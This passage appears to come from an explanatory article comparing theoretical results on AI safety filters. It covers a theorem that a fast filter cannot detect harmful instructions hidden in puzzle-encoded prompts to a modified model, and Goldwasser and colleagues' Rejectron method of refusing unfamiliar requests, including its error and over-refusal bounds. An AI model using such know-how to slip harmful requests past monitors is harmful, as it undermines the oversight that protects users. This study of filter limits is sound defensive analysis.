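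In the main theorem, the harmful instruction is hidden but the answer is not, so if the modified model responds with a recipe for a nerve agent, a filter that reads outputs could recognise it. In the theorem on outputs, the definition of harm is chosen along with the model so that no efficient filter can tell which outputs are harmful. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. They have in mind harder cases, such as a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

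The theorems also don't cover linear probes, because probes read the model's own activations. A probe might detect the harmful instruction after the model has uncovered it, but the paper doesn't prove that it would. Nor do the theorems give a missed-harm rate for real traffic, since a filter that fails completely on the constructed prompts could still catch every other harmful request.

Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed like a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but we can't tell from one example how likely this weakness is to matter.

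Ball and colleagues' assumption about speed is more realistic than their models. Developers want filters that use much less computing than the model they protect, and the probe in Anthropic's production system uses almost none. Adding a slower second stage wouldn't solve the problem, because the fast first stage couldn't distinguish the adversarial prompts from harmless ones and so wouldn't flag them. A developer could run a filter as powerful as the model on every request, but Ball and colleagues ask how the developer would then know that the filter itself was safe.

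### Refusing what looks unfamiliar

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can make few errors on any later traffic, even traffic chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. The classifier must be allowed to refuse some requests, and it must receive an unlabeled batch of the later requests before it decides which to refuse.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in four steps:

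1. Train a classifier on labelled requests from the earlier traffic.
2. Look for another rule in the concept class that agrees with it on all the labelled requests but disagrees on many of the later ones.
3. Refuse every request on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees on more than a share ε of the later requests.

This works because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If the classifier were still wrong about more than a fraction ε of the later requests, the correct rule would disagree with it that often, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. Ordinary requests are mostly unaffected, because the algorithm never refuses a labelled example and new requests from the same source are mostly like those examples.

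The batch of later requests makes hidden pockets of harm much less of a problem. In the earlier example, where each request was a single number, harmful requests could lie between any two neighbouring safe examples, so a classifier that must never err had to refuse every new request.

Rejectron instead checks where the later requests fall. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled requests, all harmless, and 10,000 later ones. With ε = 5%, Rejectron refuses everything between two neighbouring examples if more than 500 of the later requests fall there. If only three do, it can allow them, because at most three harmful requests would get through. An attacker who repeats one missed request thousands of times would therefore trigger a refusal, but ten repeats would be too few.

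With n labelled requests and n later ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, errors make up at most a share 2ε of the later traffic, and the algorithm refuses at most a share ε of ordinary traffic, where

ε = √(8v · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and v is the VC dimension of the class. For ε = δ = 5%, this takes about 78,000 labelled requests if the class is intervals on a line, and about 11 million if it is boxes in 100 dimensions. The closure algorithm needed about 33,000 for those boxes, but only for traffic that doesn't change. Some of the extra cost is unavoidable. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many, and the researchers prove that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this.

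Nobody can put a fixed limit on refusals in the new traffic, because sometimes a classifier ought to refuse most of it. The limit depends on how much has changed:

share of later traffic refused ≤ share of ordinary traffic refused + TV.

TV here compares all earlier traffic with all later traffic. If the algorithm refuses 1% of ordinary requests and TV is 0.2, it may refuse up to 21% of later ones. These could include questions from honest users who start asking about a new virus. A second result gives a tighter limit when change is gradual. At the same 1% refusal rate, refusals of requests that are at most three times as common as before can make up at most 3% of later traffic.

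### Where the positive guarantee stops

The error bound is again a share of all requests, so it must be very strict when harmful requests are rare. The developer can set a much lower error limit by accepting more refusals of ordinary requests. Apart from constants and logarithms, an error limit of ε gives a refusal rate of about v/(nε), where n is the number of labelled requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, missing at most 5% of the harmful ones requires an ε of 0.000005. For intervals, where v = 2, keeping refusals to 5% then takes at least 8 million labelled requests, and the omitted factors would raise that number considerably.

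Timing matters even more for a chatbot, because users expect an answer within seconds. The guarantee against an attacker who knows everything holds only if the system sees the whole batch before it answers any of it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method afterwards, for example once a day, to find suspicious clusters. This could reveal a new kind of attack, but the chatbot would already have given the harmful answers.

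A developer can also apply yesterday's refusals to today's requests. The guarantee then covers ordinary drift, as long as both days' requests come from the same source, but not an attacker who has noticed what the system now refuses.

The correct labels must not change either, so a new policy requires new training data. If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee is much weaker. When the best rule misclassifies about 1% of both earlier and later requests, the researchers show that no method can in general keep the combined rate of errors and refusals below 10%, the square root of 1%, up to a constant factor.

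The refusals may also fall mainly on people whose requests were missing from the training data, such as speakers of one language. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where such uneven refusals would be harmful, and recommend collecting more varied data instead.

### The assumptions side by side

| | Certificate from calibration data | Goldwasser and colleagues | Ball and colleagues, main theorem |
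|---|---|---|---|
| Later requests | from the same source as the calibration examples | anything, even if an attacker knows the classifier | adversarial prompts made to resemble harmless ones |
| What makes a request harmful | a fixed policy | a fixed rule from a class with finite VC dimension | what the modified model does with it |
| What the developer has | labelled harmful examples | labelled earlier requests and unlabelled later ones | training data and the ability to query the model |
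| Computing | enough to run the classifier on the examples | enough to find the best-fitting rule in the class | much less for the filter than for the model |
| Conclusion | missed-harm rate at most α, with confidence 1 − δ | few errors on later traffic and few refusals of ordinary traffic | for some models, a filter must miss nearly all adversarial prompts or refuse nearly all harmless ones like them |

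The last two results are compatible because a rule that can be learned from few examples may still take too long to apply. A class that contains only the correct rule has a VC dimension of zero, so by the formula for Rejectron it needs very few examples. But the algorithm also has to apply that rule to requests, and in Ball and colleagues' construction this means solving the puzzles, which the filter doesn't have time to do.

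If the developer uses a class of simpler rules that the filter can apply, the class no longer contains the correct rule, so Rejectron's guarantee no longer holds. Refusing unfamiliar requests doesn't help either, because a fast filter can't tell the adversarial prompts from familiar ones. More labelled examples wouldn't change this, but a filter with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzles.
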